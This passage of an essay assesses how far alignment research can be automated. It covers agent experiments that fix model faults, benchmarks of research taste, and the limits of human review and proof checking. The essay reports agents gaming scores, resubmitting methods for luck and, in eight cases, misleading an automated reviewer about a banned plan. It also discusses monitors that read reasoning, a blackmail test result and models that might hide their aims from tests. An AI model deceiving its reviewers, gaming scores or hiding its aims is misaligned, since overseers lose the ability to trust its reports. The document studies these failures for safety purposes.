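The second experiment, from August, put more effort into the evaluation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to remove one fault at a time. Four agents first surveyed the literature, and then five research agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each research agent would read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, choose a method, and write it up as a short paper before seeing how it performed. A monitoring model checked the code, and if it approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score.

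Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions.

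Chen and colleagues found a method that helped with all ten faults, though not equally:

| Fault | What the model does | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it handles | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Gives in to a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% |
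| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 221 | 26% |

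Scores rose steadily as the agents tried more methods, but some faults were much harder to fix than others. Sycophancy improved the least, even though the agents made the most attempts to fix it.

The gains transferred better than in April. For all ten faults, the leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The selected methods also reduced almost every fault in Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behavior and then scores the replies. The results did not generalize when agents optimized a single benchmark, so the people who assembled several different benchmarks for each fault made an important contribution.

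The methods reduced the ability to follow instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, which the scores do not show. These methods passed the capability check because it has so few test questions that it can only detect a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Another version of the paper has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

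### What people contributed in August

People chose the faults, the benchmarks, the target models and the rules. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. With four to six benchmarks for each fault, this could come to 2,000 items or more in total. They would have had the same amount to read if the agents had tried ten times as many methods.

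They also closed some of the loopholes found in April. Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the test questions, so they could not extract labels one at a time. A monitor later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and Anthropic warns that it worked partly because such plans still tend to appear in this model's written reasoning.

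The size of the agents' advantage over human researchers depends on which human ideas they are compared with. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, compared with an average of 20% for the human ideas. But the best human idea was far better than the average one, and the agents' best method outperformed it by only 20%.

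The people also had a single attempt and never saw a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the score. A researcher who had seen that result could have adjusted the method and tried again. Chen and colleagues see the experiment as support for a division of labor in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct comparison. An agent's model fees were about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

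Human guidance had been very useful in April, but in August thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose for themselves. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The August agents used a newer model, which may explain part of this. Both sets of runs also used the literature survey. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although this was only one run of each kind. The agents mostly refined ideas from the survey, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique.

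So the agents may have needed no new human ideas because they could draw on many that were already published. Relying on published ideas hardly makes output depend on headcount, since even an organization with few employees can read the literature. This would not work as well for a problem that nobody has written much about.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closes 72%.

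The idea that failed in April's production trial was found on small models. Here the agent searched on the large model itself, which may be why it did better. But it was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and Anthropic's own training has to deal with many faults besides these ten. The result still suggests that organizations with access to an unreleased model, and enough chips to retrain it dozens of times, can do alignment work that others can't.

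### Tests by other groups

Several other teams automated parts of alignment work in 2026, usually giving the agents less freedom. A Google team used AlphaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly modify the best programs found so far, to search for better safety probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also describes using AlphaEvolve to find more effective attack prompts. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that fixes safety failures through further training, with minimal human help. It came from the same Anthropic program as the two larger studies.

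*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, automated the search for better safety training. In each round, the system attacks a model, collects the successful attacks, and tests combinations of training methods and data in small trials. It then runs the most promising combinations at full scale and keeps the safest resulting model that still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. Across four models, the average success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack not used in training, fell from 86% to 31%. People supplied the initial attacks and training methods and set the search procedure and evaluation, so the agents had less to invent than Anthropic's agents did.

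In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave agents a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match a recognizable concept. The agents had to find which of 131,072 features best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 65.8, against 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond only to text that matches the concept (92.9 against 98.9), but much worse at finding features that push the model's output towards the concept when amplified (31.5 against 57.8).

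Unlike the agents in the Anthropic studies, these agents got no score until they had submitted their final answer. They had to design and interpret their own measurements, which Tan and colleagues found they often misread. The problem was outcome-gradable for the experimenters but not for the agents while they worked. This may partly explain the weaker results, which suggest that success in the other experiments depended on frequent, reliable feedback as well as on the agents' skill.

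### Can agents design the evaluations?

If evaluations are the new bottleneck, agents could design those too. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They had an agent create benchmarks for research agents and revise them over ten rounds, using feedback from models that attempted the tasks and from a model that judged their quality. Working on its own, the agent produced a benchmark so easy that Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the process, scored 98 out of 100.

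For a benchmark about whether a paper's authors have answered their reviewers' criticisms, a one-sentence instruction from a person lowered Opus 5's score to 83, and a detailed specification with selected source material lowered it to 66. For another, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed help lowered the score only from 91 to 84. There was only one unaided run, each benchmark had ten tasks, and none of the benchmarks measured alignment. A low score also proves little by itself, since a broken task is hard too. But the experiment supports Wen and colleagues' view of where people are still needed, at least with the models of autumn 2026.

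People could also try to make more problems gradable. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay on automated alignment research, proposes that people could write a scoring rubric for some less clear-cut problems, let agents optimize against it, and refine it until it is hard to game. April's experiment suggests that this could take several rounds, with someone looking for unforeseen exploits in each.

### How much of the field these tests cover

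*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates alignment experiments from the direct work of making a particular model better aligned and from conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Wen and colleagues automated experiments, and Chen and colleagues automated experiments and direct work. In both studies, people had already done the conceptual part when they chose the score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) argues that alignment research involves many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. The two studies left such tasks out. Agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the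 papers' authors firmly rejected both results.

On alignment problems with trusted scores, more agent-hours produced better results, and nobody had to direct the agents between attempts. The compute-share model is roughly right about execution on these problems, but it is less clear how far it holds at larger scales. Wen and colleagues think thousands of agents could compress months of research into hours, but their own team had only nine agents.

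Agents can also solve a gradable problem so nearly completely that little is left to improve. With the PGR already at 0.97 on the chat data, even a thousand more agents could add almost nothing there, and they would need a harder dataset or a new problem to be useful. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each attempted fix would be slow and expensive. An organization with plenty of agents could therefore run out of good problems quickly and have to wait for its people to prepare more.

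## Choosing problems and judging directions

Someone has to choose a problem before agents can search for a solution. This takes research taste, which covers several skills, and AI has progressed much further in some of them than in others.

### Three skills called taste

The largest decisions are about which problem matters most. An alignment team might spend a year on flattery, which users encounter every day, or on models that behave well only when they notice they are being tested. The second problem may be rarer, but it would make every other safety test less trustworthy. The team has to choose before it has results on either.

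Once a team has a problem, it needs a question that an experiment can answer. Africa calls this step formalization, and one of his examples is a model's persona, the character it seems to take on. A persona could be a state that the model tends to return to, a hidden factor behind many of its answers, or a cluster of similar patterns in its internal activity. Each definition requires different measurements, and the wrong definition can produce a precise answer that has little to do with the original problem.

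Researchers repeatedly have to choose the next step within a project. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave much more broadly. An obvious objection was that the training had just stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, as a jailbreak does. The team tested this and found that the model still refused them. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, treats this check as a good example of taste, because the team had to guess which dull explanation a skeptic would raise and find an experiment to rule it out.

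A project involves choosing one problem, framing the question a few times and picking many next steps. Suppose people spend 20 hours choosing the problem, 40 hours framing the question and 100 hours picking next steps. If AI takes over picking next steps, human time falls from 160 hours to 60, so the same staff can lead 2.7 times as many projects. After that, making the AI better at picking next steps saves no more human time, and the number of projects depends on how many people can choose and frame problems.

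### What better taste is worth

Taste determines what fraction of experiments are worth running. Suppose a team runs 200 experiments a month and one in twenty produces a useful result, for a total of 10. If better choices raise that rate to one in ten, the team gets 20 useful results, as many as it would get from 400 experiments at the old rate. A university with half as much compute as a company could therefore keep up by choosing twice as well.

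The two routes stop being equivalent once somebody has to look at the results. If an experiment costs $c$ to run and $v$ to judge, and the hit rate is $p$, each useful result costs

$$\frac{c+v}{p}$$

Suppose each experiment costs \$20 in compute and 5% of experiments produce a useful result (the hit rate). If a program scores them for free, a useful result costs \$400, and halving the price of compute would save as much as doubling the hit rate. If a researcher paid \$150 an hour needs an hour to judge each experiment, a useful result costs \$3,400. Doubling the hit rate would halve that to \$1,700, but free compute would lower it only to \$3,000.

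A large number of experiments can thus substitute for taste when each one needs few resources and the scores are clear, as was the case for the agents in Anthropic's two studies. Taste still had some value there, since nine short suggestions from people raised the score in April by about 0.3. Quantity is a poor substitute when each experiment requires a large training run or a person has to interpret the result. Running more experiments also doesn't help when the question is badly framed, because almost none of them will succeed.

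Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured taste as a multiplier. A model that reaches an expert's score in half the computing time counts as having twice the expert's taste. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight problems in AI development, and compared 20 models with the best expert attempt. Everyone had up to 40 hours on a single GPU. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

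On a problem that someone else has posed and made easy to score, the best model now chooses experiments better than experts do. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the multipliers fell by roughly half. With so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts could see the score, so it is unclear how much hiding it would have hurt them. The models were also less careful about noise than the strongest experts, who first measured how much results varied between identical runs. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

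### Anthropic's next-step test

Real projects rarely have such a clear score. Anthropic tested models on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it recovered. Anthropic gave a model the work up to that point and asked it to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

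In every case, the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so a model could often win just by suggesting something else. These percentages therefore do not mean that the model has better judgment than the researcher. Anthropic makes the same point and uses the test mainly to compare models over time. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

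A rough calculation combines the two results. If a share $d$ of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, the model would win

$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d)$$

of the time, which reaches one half when $d$ is about 68%. Researchers would have to go astray in two decisions out of three before the model's choices were better more often than theirs. The calculation is crude, because the second set favors the researchers just as the first favors the model, and many real decisions are neither detours nor especially strong. Nobody has published a figure for those.

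The AI judge is another reason for caution. It had information about how the researcher's path turned out, but nobody had tried the model's path, so it was comparing a known mistake with an untested plan. It may also favor reasoning that resembles its own. The 20% figure shows that it did not automatically prefer the models' plans, though it could still have been wrong about many of the detours. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress because both models were tested on the same moments, but part of the rise could come from newer models writing in a style that the judge rates more highly.

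In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by using decisions where agents had tried both directions. They collected 502 such decision points from engineering and research tasks and asked 14 models which direction had worked out better. A model had to answer correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 59.7%. On average, models were right 62% of the time when a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21% of the time when settling the matter required substantial later work. Longer reasoning did not help. Alignment has many decisions that only substantial later work can settle, such as whether a training method that works on today's models is worth developing for much stronger ones.

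The LessWrong post tested how well models choose next steps in research, using four recent alignment papers. Models saw only each paper's headline finding and had 64 proposals to guess the hidden experiments. Together, seven models guessed all eight experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. The newer Claude Fable 5 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a commenter objected, four papers are a tiny sample, and a proposal may be good even if it isn't in the paper.

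### Predicting which ideas will work

An organization could avoid many experiments if models could predict which ideas would succeed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tests whether models can tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, did better on the papers' benchmarks. On 1,585 test pairs, off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 other pairs and could search the literature was right 77% of the time. On 45 harder pairs, it scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system scored 63.6%.

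Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model. They assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas about language processing and kept 869 for testing. After training, the small model judged 77.1% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The scoring was strict, and guessing would get 25%. The small model's accuracy fell to about 46% on other subjects, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, which was no better than GPT-5's. Much of what it had learned apparently applied only to language processing.

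One study of this kind, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI could predict if training a particular model on a particular dataset would make it more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in some other way. Frontier models that only read a sample of the data were close to chance, with Claude Fable 5 right 51% of the time on a balanced test. A purpose-built forecaster reached 69.7% by combining an AI auditor's reading of the data with records of how often each fault had appeared in weaker models. That result is interesting, but the forecaster is probably not accurate enough to replace the experiment.

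All these trained systems learned from hundreds or thousands of past cases with clear outcomes. No such cases exist for the larger questions in alignment, because nobody has yet seen which methods succeed in aligning systems smarter than people.

Agents are also not very good at ranking their own ideas. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose and rank small follow-up experiments, five at a time. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. In 38% of cases, the model's first choice was the experiment that AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model wrote down first was the most valued about as often, so the ranking added little or nothing. About 44% of the proposals were obvious follow-ups, and only 5% opened a new direction. Kanke didn't test human researchers, who might have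 struggled as well.

### Ranking proposals as experts do

A quick experiment cannot settle which problem deserves attention, so most tests of this skill compare models with expert opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude. At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement on their most confident judgments was 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. They estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77% of these right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and all the others scored within the range of chance.

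Part of the gap may be easy to close. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy on the 18 pairs most affected rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. Models may also approve proposals too readily. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals that human reviewers had rated for soundness, and found a strong bias towards approval.

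Other studies report that models agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals had a correlation of 0.56, and the three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge comparing ten pairs of AI-written reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Matching experts is a weak test when they agree so little. *TASTE* is a stronger test because it keeps only the pairs with a fairly clear human preference.

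Real-world outcomes would test research judgment better than opinions do, but the available ones are poor measures of importance. A model that perfectly predicted what will be popular might still be a bad guide to what alignment needs. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) found that AI rankings were no worse than human ones at picking the proposals that later led to publications. *TastyBench*, an early attempt at a benchmark for research taste, had models predict which of 38 papers would gather citations fastest, and they did badly. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 624 forecasts of a field's next ideas. Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1, perhaps partly because their forecasts were broader and so easier to fulfill.

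AI companies do not seem to have handed these choices to agents. Kanke cites a METR review of agents inside four frontier companies in early 2026, which found no sign that any company let agents set its research agenda or budget.

### Is judgment the lasting bottleneck?

In March 2026, Africa named formalization and strategic judgment as the main bottleneck, based on what makes a task easy to automate. AI takes over a task sooner if people can specify it clearly and check the output easily, if feedback is quick and training data plentiful, and if the task does not draw on many fields at once. Formalization does poorly on most of these criteria. AI can propose twenty definitions of a vague concern, but a person still has to recognize which one captures the original worry. Africa expected this kind of help to make formalization about twice as productive, with no larger jump before September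 2027. Researchers on three of the five agendas he considered say they have not yet found the right precise questions.

Africa admits that the evidence is thin. He knew of no good benchmark for formalization, and his case for strategic judgment rests mostly on the fact that hardly anyone claims to have automated it. The later results from *TASTE* fit his view, while *TasteVal* mostly concerns next steps, which he expected AI to master sooner. He also gives two ways he could be wrong. What people experience as intuition may turn out to be a search that a machine can carry out, and better tools for checking alignment claims would help AI with formalization by providing the quick feedback it lacks.

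Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, are less convinced that taste will hold AI back. They think it may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving riddles. The recent progress on next steps supports this, and training helps. Pan and colleagues improved a model's decisions by training it on the reasoning of a teacher model that knew the right answer, and the model then completed more software tasks. But that method needs cases with known outcomes. For choosing alignment problems, the nearest substitute is expert opinion, and the experts in *TASTE* hardly agreed until they had talked to each other. A model trained on their opinions would also learn their mistakes.

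Favaro and Clark also reply that most progress needs little taste. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well. Even if AI never acquired taste, people would only have to set directions, which is a small fraction of the work. This may well be true of AI development in general, but output would still depend on headcount. If direction-setting is 5% of the work, then by Amdahl's law each researcher can produce at most twenty times as much, and an organization that wants more has to hire.

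The reply applies to alignment only where researchers can see the failures. A new model that is worse at coding will score lower on coding tests. Some alignment failures are just as visible: the blackmail turned up in a test, and agents reduced ten known faults largely by trial and error. But if a model hides its aims well enough to pass every test, researchers have no visible failure to correct. The LessWrong post warns that "tasteless" automated research could therefore speed up capabilities while safety falls behind. It quotes Bowkis and colleagues, who point out that every safety assessment ends in a single decision about a frontier model. If the research behind that decision is wrong, researchers may not get a chance to correct it.

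The measurements suggest the same limit. Models lost about half their advantage in *TasteVal* when they could not see the score, and they did no better than chance in Pan and colleagues' test when the deciding evidence came late. So Favaro and Clark's second reply is probably right about the parts of alignment that already have good tests, but weak for the parts that most need new ones.

Weak feedback is bad for human judgment too. Experts could not predict which published ideas had worked, and nobody has shown that they are good at choosing among alignment problems that may take years to resolve. If organizations keep people in charge of those choices, it will be partly out of preference, and not only because AI is known to be worse.

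Who the researchers are may also matter more here than how many there are. Africa would hire many more researchers with good taste, though he has low confidence in this view. One well-chosen problem can occupy thousands of agents, and agents in any sector can work on it once it is published.

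## Checking the results

Once people have chosen a problem, agents can produce results on it faster than anyone can read them. Somebody has to verify each result before others rely on it.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an organization has 20 researchers who each spend 10 hours a week on checking, and one result takes 8 hours to check. In general, $n$ researchers who give $g$ hours a week each, at $t$ hours per result, can check

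$$V = \frac{n\,g}{t}$$

results a week. Here that is 25, however many agents the organization runs. If the agents produce 1,000 results a week, the other 975 either wait or go out unchecked.

Reviewers also miss errors. Suppose 30% of results are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones and never reject a correct one. Of every 100 results they review, they accept 70 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 8% of what they accept is wrong. That may be tolerable for a single finding, but research builds on earlier research. If a safety conclusion depends on ten accepted results with independent errors, the chance that all ten are right is about 44%.

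The organization could check results faster and less carefully. If reviewers spent 4 hours on each result and caught half the errors, they would get through 50 a week. They would accept 35 correct results instead of 17.5, but also 7.5 wrong ones instead of 1.5. This might be a good trade if a mistake only leads to one wasted follow-up experiment, but it is a bad one if the mistake is believing that a model is safe to release.

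An alternative is to let an AI reviewer read everything first and pass on only what looks sound. Let $p$ be the share of submissions that are valid, $a$ the fraction of valid submissions that the filter passes, and $b$ the fraction of invalid ones that it lets through. Among the results that reach people, the valid share is then

$$q = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

The table assumes a filter that passes 90% of valid submissions and 20% of invalid ones, and reviewers who check 25 results a week.

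| Valid share of submissions | Valid results checked per week, no filter | With filter | Gain | Submissions needed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17.5 | 22.8 | 1.3 times | 36 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 8.3 | 3.3 times | 93 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 1.1 | 4.3 times | 121 |

When most submissions are valid, reviewers waste little time, and even a perfect filter could raise their yield only 1.4 times. When almost none are valid, the filter's gain approaches $a/b$, which is 4.5 here. A filter therefore suits an organization whose agents produce a lot of mostly bad work, because it can discard most of that work and still have enough to review. But people still check only 25 results a week, so even a perfect filter can't yield more than 25 valid ones. To exceed that limit, the organization has to hire reviewers, give them more hours or make each check faster.

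### Why alignment results take long to check

How long a check takes depends on how much the reviewer already knows about where the work came from. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by considering the authors' reputations and the publisher's review process. Most people do some of both. A manager who reads an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee hid on purpose. That check is good enough if the manager also has reason to think the employee isn't hiding any bugs.

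Researchers usually have this kind of evidence about their colleagues but less of it about AI agents. Agents may play to a reviewer's biases, or exploit a flawed score, as Anthropic's automated researchers did. The eight hours that are enough for a colleague's result may therefore be too few for an identical-looking one from an agent.

Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. "Number go up" work has a crisp measure, such as how well a language model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, reviewers must answer vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it, but new experiments and mathematical proofs keep narrowing the range of defensible answers. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much forecasting, people can only think and argue, and they often disagree for a very long time. Relativity was a great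 conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Lowering a model's measured rate of sycophancy is "number go up" work. Testing whether auditors can find an objective that experimenters have hidden in a model is normal science, which Carlsmith thinks is about as easy to evaluate in alignment as in biology. In some ways it is easier, since the experiments run at computer speed and researchers can look inside the model. Threat models, formal definitions of agency and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) are largely conceptual, and he worries most about these. Conceptual work is also hard to avoid, because even if every experiment behind a safety case is sound, someone has to judge whether together they support the conclusion.

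A comment on the essay adds a reason to think that capabilities research, which aims to make AI more able, will always be easier to check than alignment research. If a company is wrong about which research makes its models more capable, its revenue will eventually show it, but the final test for alignment is human judgment, which may be faulty. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed. This slightly overstates the contrast, because users notice and complain about some alignment failures. But sales figures wouldn't reveal a model that behaves well only until it gets a chance to misbehave.

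Another commenter pointed out that when an AI is asked whether a piece of research is missing something important, a person can usually check any gap it names but has nothing to check if it says the work looks complete. This is a problem for alignment, where many of the most important results are that something wasn't found, such as hidden aims in an audit or blind spots in a monitor.

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. Businesses want AI that can design products and plan strategies, and those are also hard to grade, so a lot of money will go into evaluation methods that alignment researchers can borrow. He concedes that the methods might arrive too late, after AI has already automated most of its own development. The agents also need only match the best human experts at first, and judging work at that level is much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence. He mainly proposes automating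 the experimental part of alignment first, because people can check it, and then using the automated labor to find better ways of checking the conceptual part.

He also suggests that agents could carry on while people read the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. Agents would no longer have to wait for review, but people would still check only 25 results a week. If they find in week ten that a result from week one was wrong, everything agents have built on it is in doubt.

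### What proof checkers did for mathematics

Mathematics has gone further than any other field in automating verification. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog about Lean, reports that three of the papers without Lean code have already turned out to contain a sign error.

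A proof checker determines whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the intended one. The post gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. The Lean version looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

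An expert would notice this at once, but for other theorems, just reading the formal statement and its definitions is a large job. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's trusted library. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, for which about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial. The blog's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with a machine-checked proof could easily assume so.

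Running the checker can be an obstacle. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Xena's author tried to compile it, but his computer ran out of memory. Although he was an outside reviewer with plenty of expertise, he still depended on Anthropic for compute, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The same division of labor arose when a committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed OpenAI's formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the proof's definitions and problem statement with the standard ones, and the formal version with the informal one. They had finished by November 25. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026)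 reports that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

Other people have since sent in their own work on the problem, and the committee says it cannot promise to review every submission. It released OpenAI's remaining material and labeled each item as not yet assessed.

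In cryptography, experts had to work out what a theorem meant in practice. On November 16 Anthropic privately shared new results on lattice problems, the basis of several encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The most prominent was a quantum attack that needs more computation as one of the system's parameters, $n$, increases, but the increase is far slower than for earlier attacks. Two weeks later the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel pointed out that the standards keep $n$ fixed at 256 and become more secure by increasing a different parameter. At that size the new attack needs much more computation than the old ones, and even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to carry it out. A proof checker can confirm the growth rate, but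 someone has to know how the standards are built to see that nobody's messages are at risk. The panel did use AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it needs.

In all these cases, machine checking made $t$ much smaller, but not zero. Confirming every step of a long proof by hand could take referees years, whereas these reviews took weeks. But the reviews also needed expertise that is rarer than the ability to follow a proof line by line.

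Some parts of alignment could have similar checkers. Researchers have tried to define formally when a model can be defended against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. Lean can check theorems about such a definition. Engineers can also prove properties of the software around an agent, such as that no sequence of commands lets it out of its sandbox, provided their formal description matches the real sandbox. For experiments, the nearest equivalent is a program that reruns the code, compares the numbers with those in the paper and looks for test questions that have leaked into the training data. AI already does much of this well. On CORE-Bench, a test in which models reproduce published results from the original code and data, Anthropic reports that models went from roughly 20% success in 2024 to nearly complete success fifteen months later.

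Reproducing a result shows that the numbers are real, but the interpretation can still be wrong. Alignment researchers also have no agreed statement of the field's central claims to prove. The Yang–Mills committee could see that OpenAI's theorem was too weak because physicists have a standard account of what Yang–Mills theory is. A reviewer checking a proof that a model has good values would have to judge the definition of good values as well as the proof.

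### Where review is already short

Anthropic has already run into this limit in its own engineering. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of it. As the volume grew, Anthropic found that human code review had become a new bottleneck. If engineers once spent 10% of their time reading each other's code, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 80% of their time. The company also reports that its staff now produces far more new ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue.

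Scientific conferences are under similar strain. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 people. ICLR 2027, another large conference, received about 60,000 submissions, according to a social media post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026).

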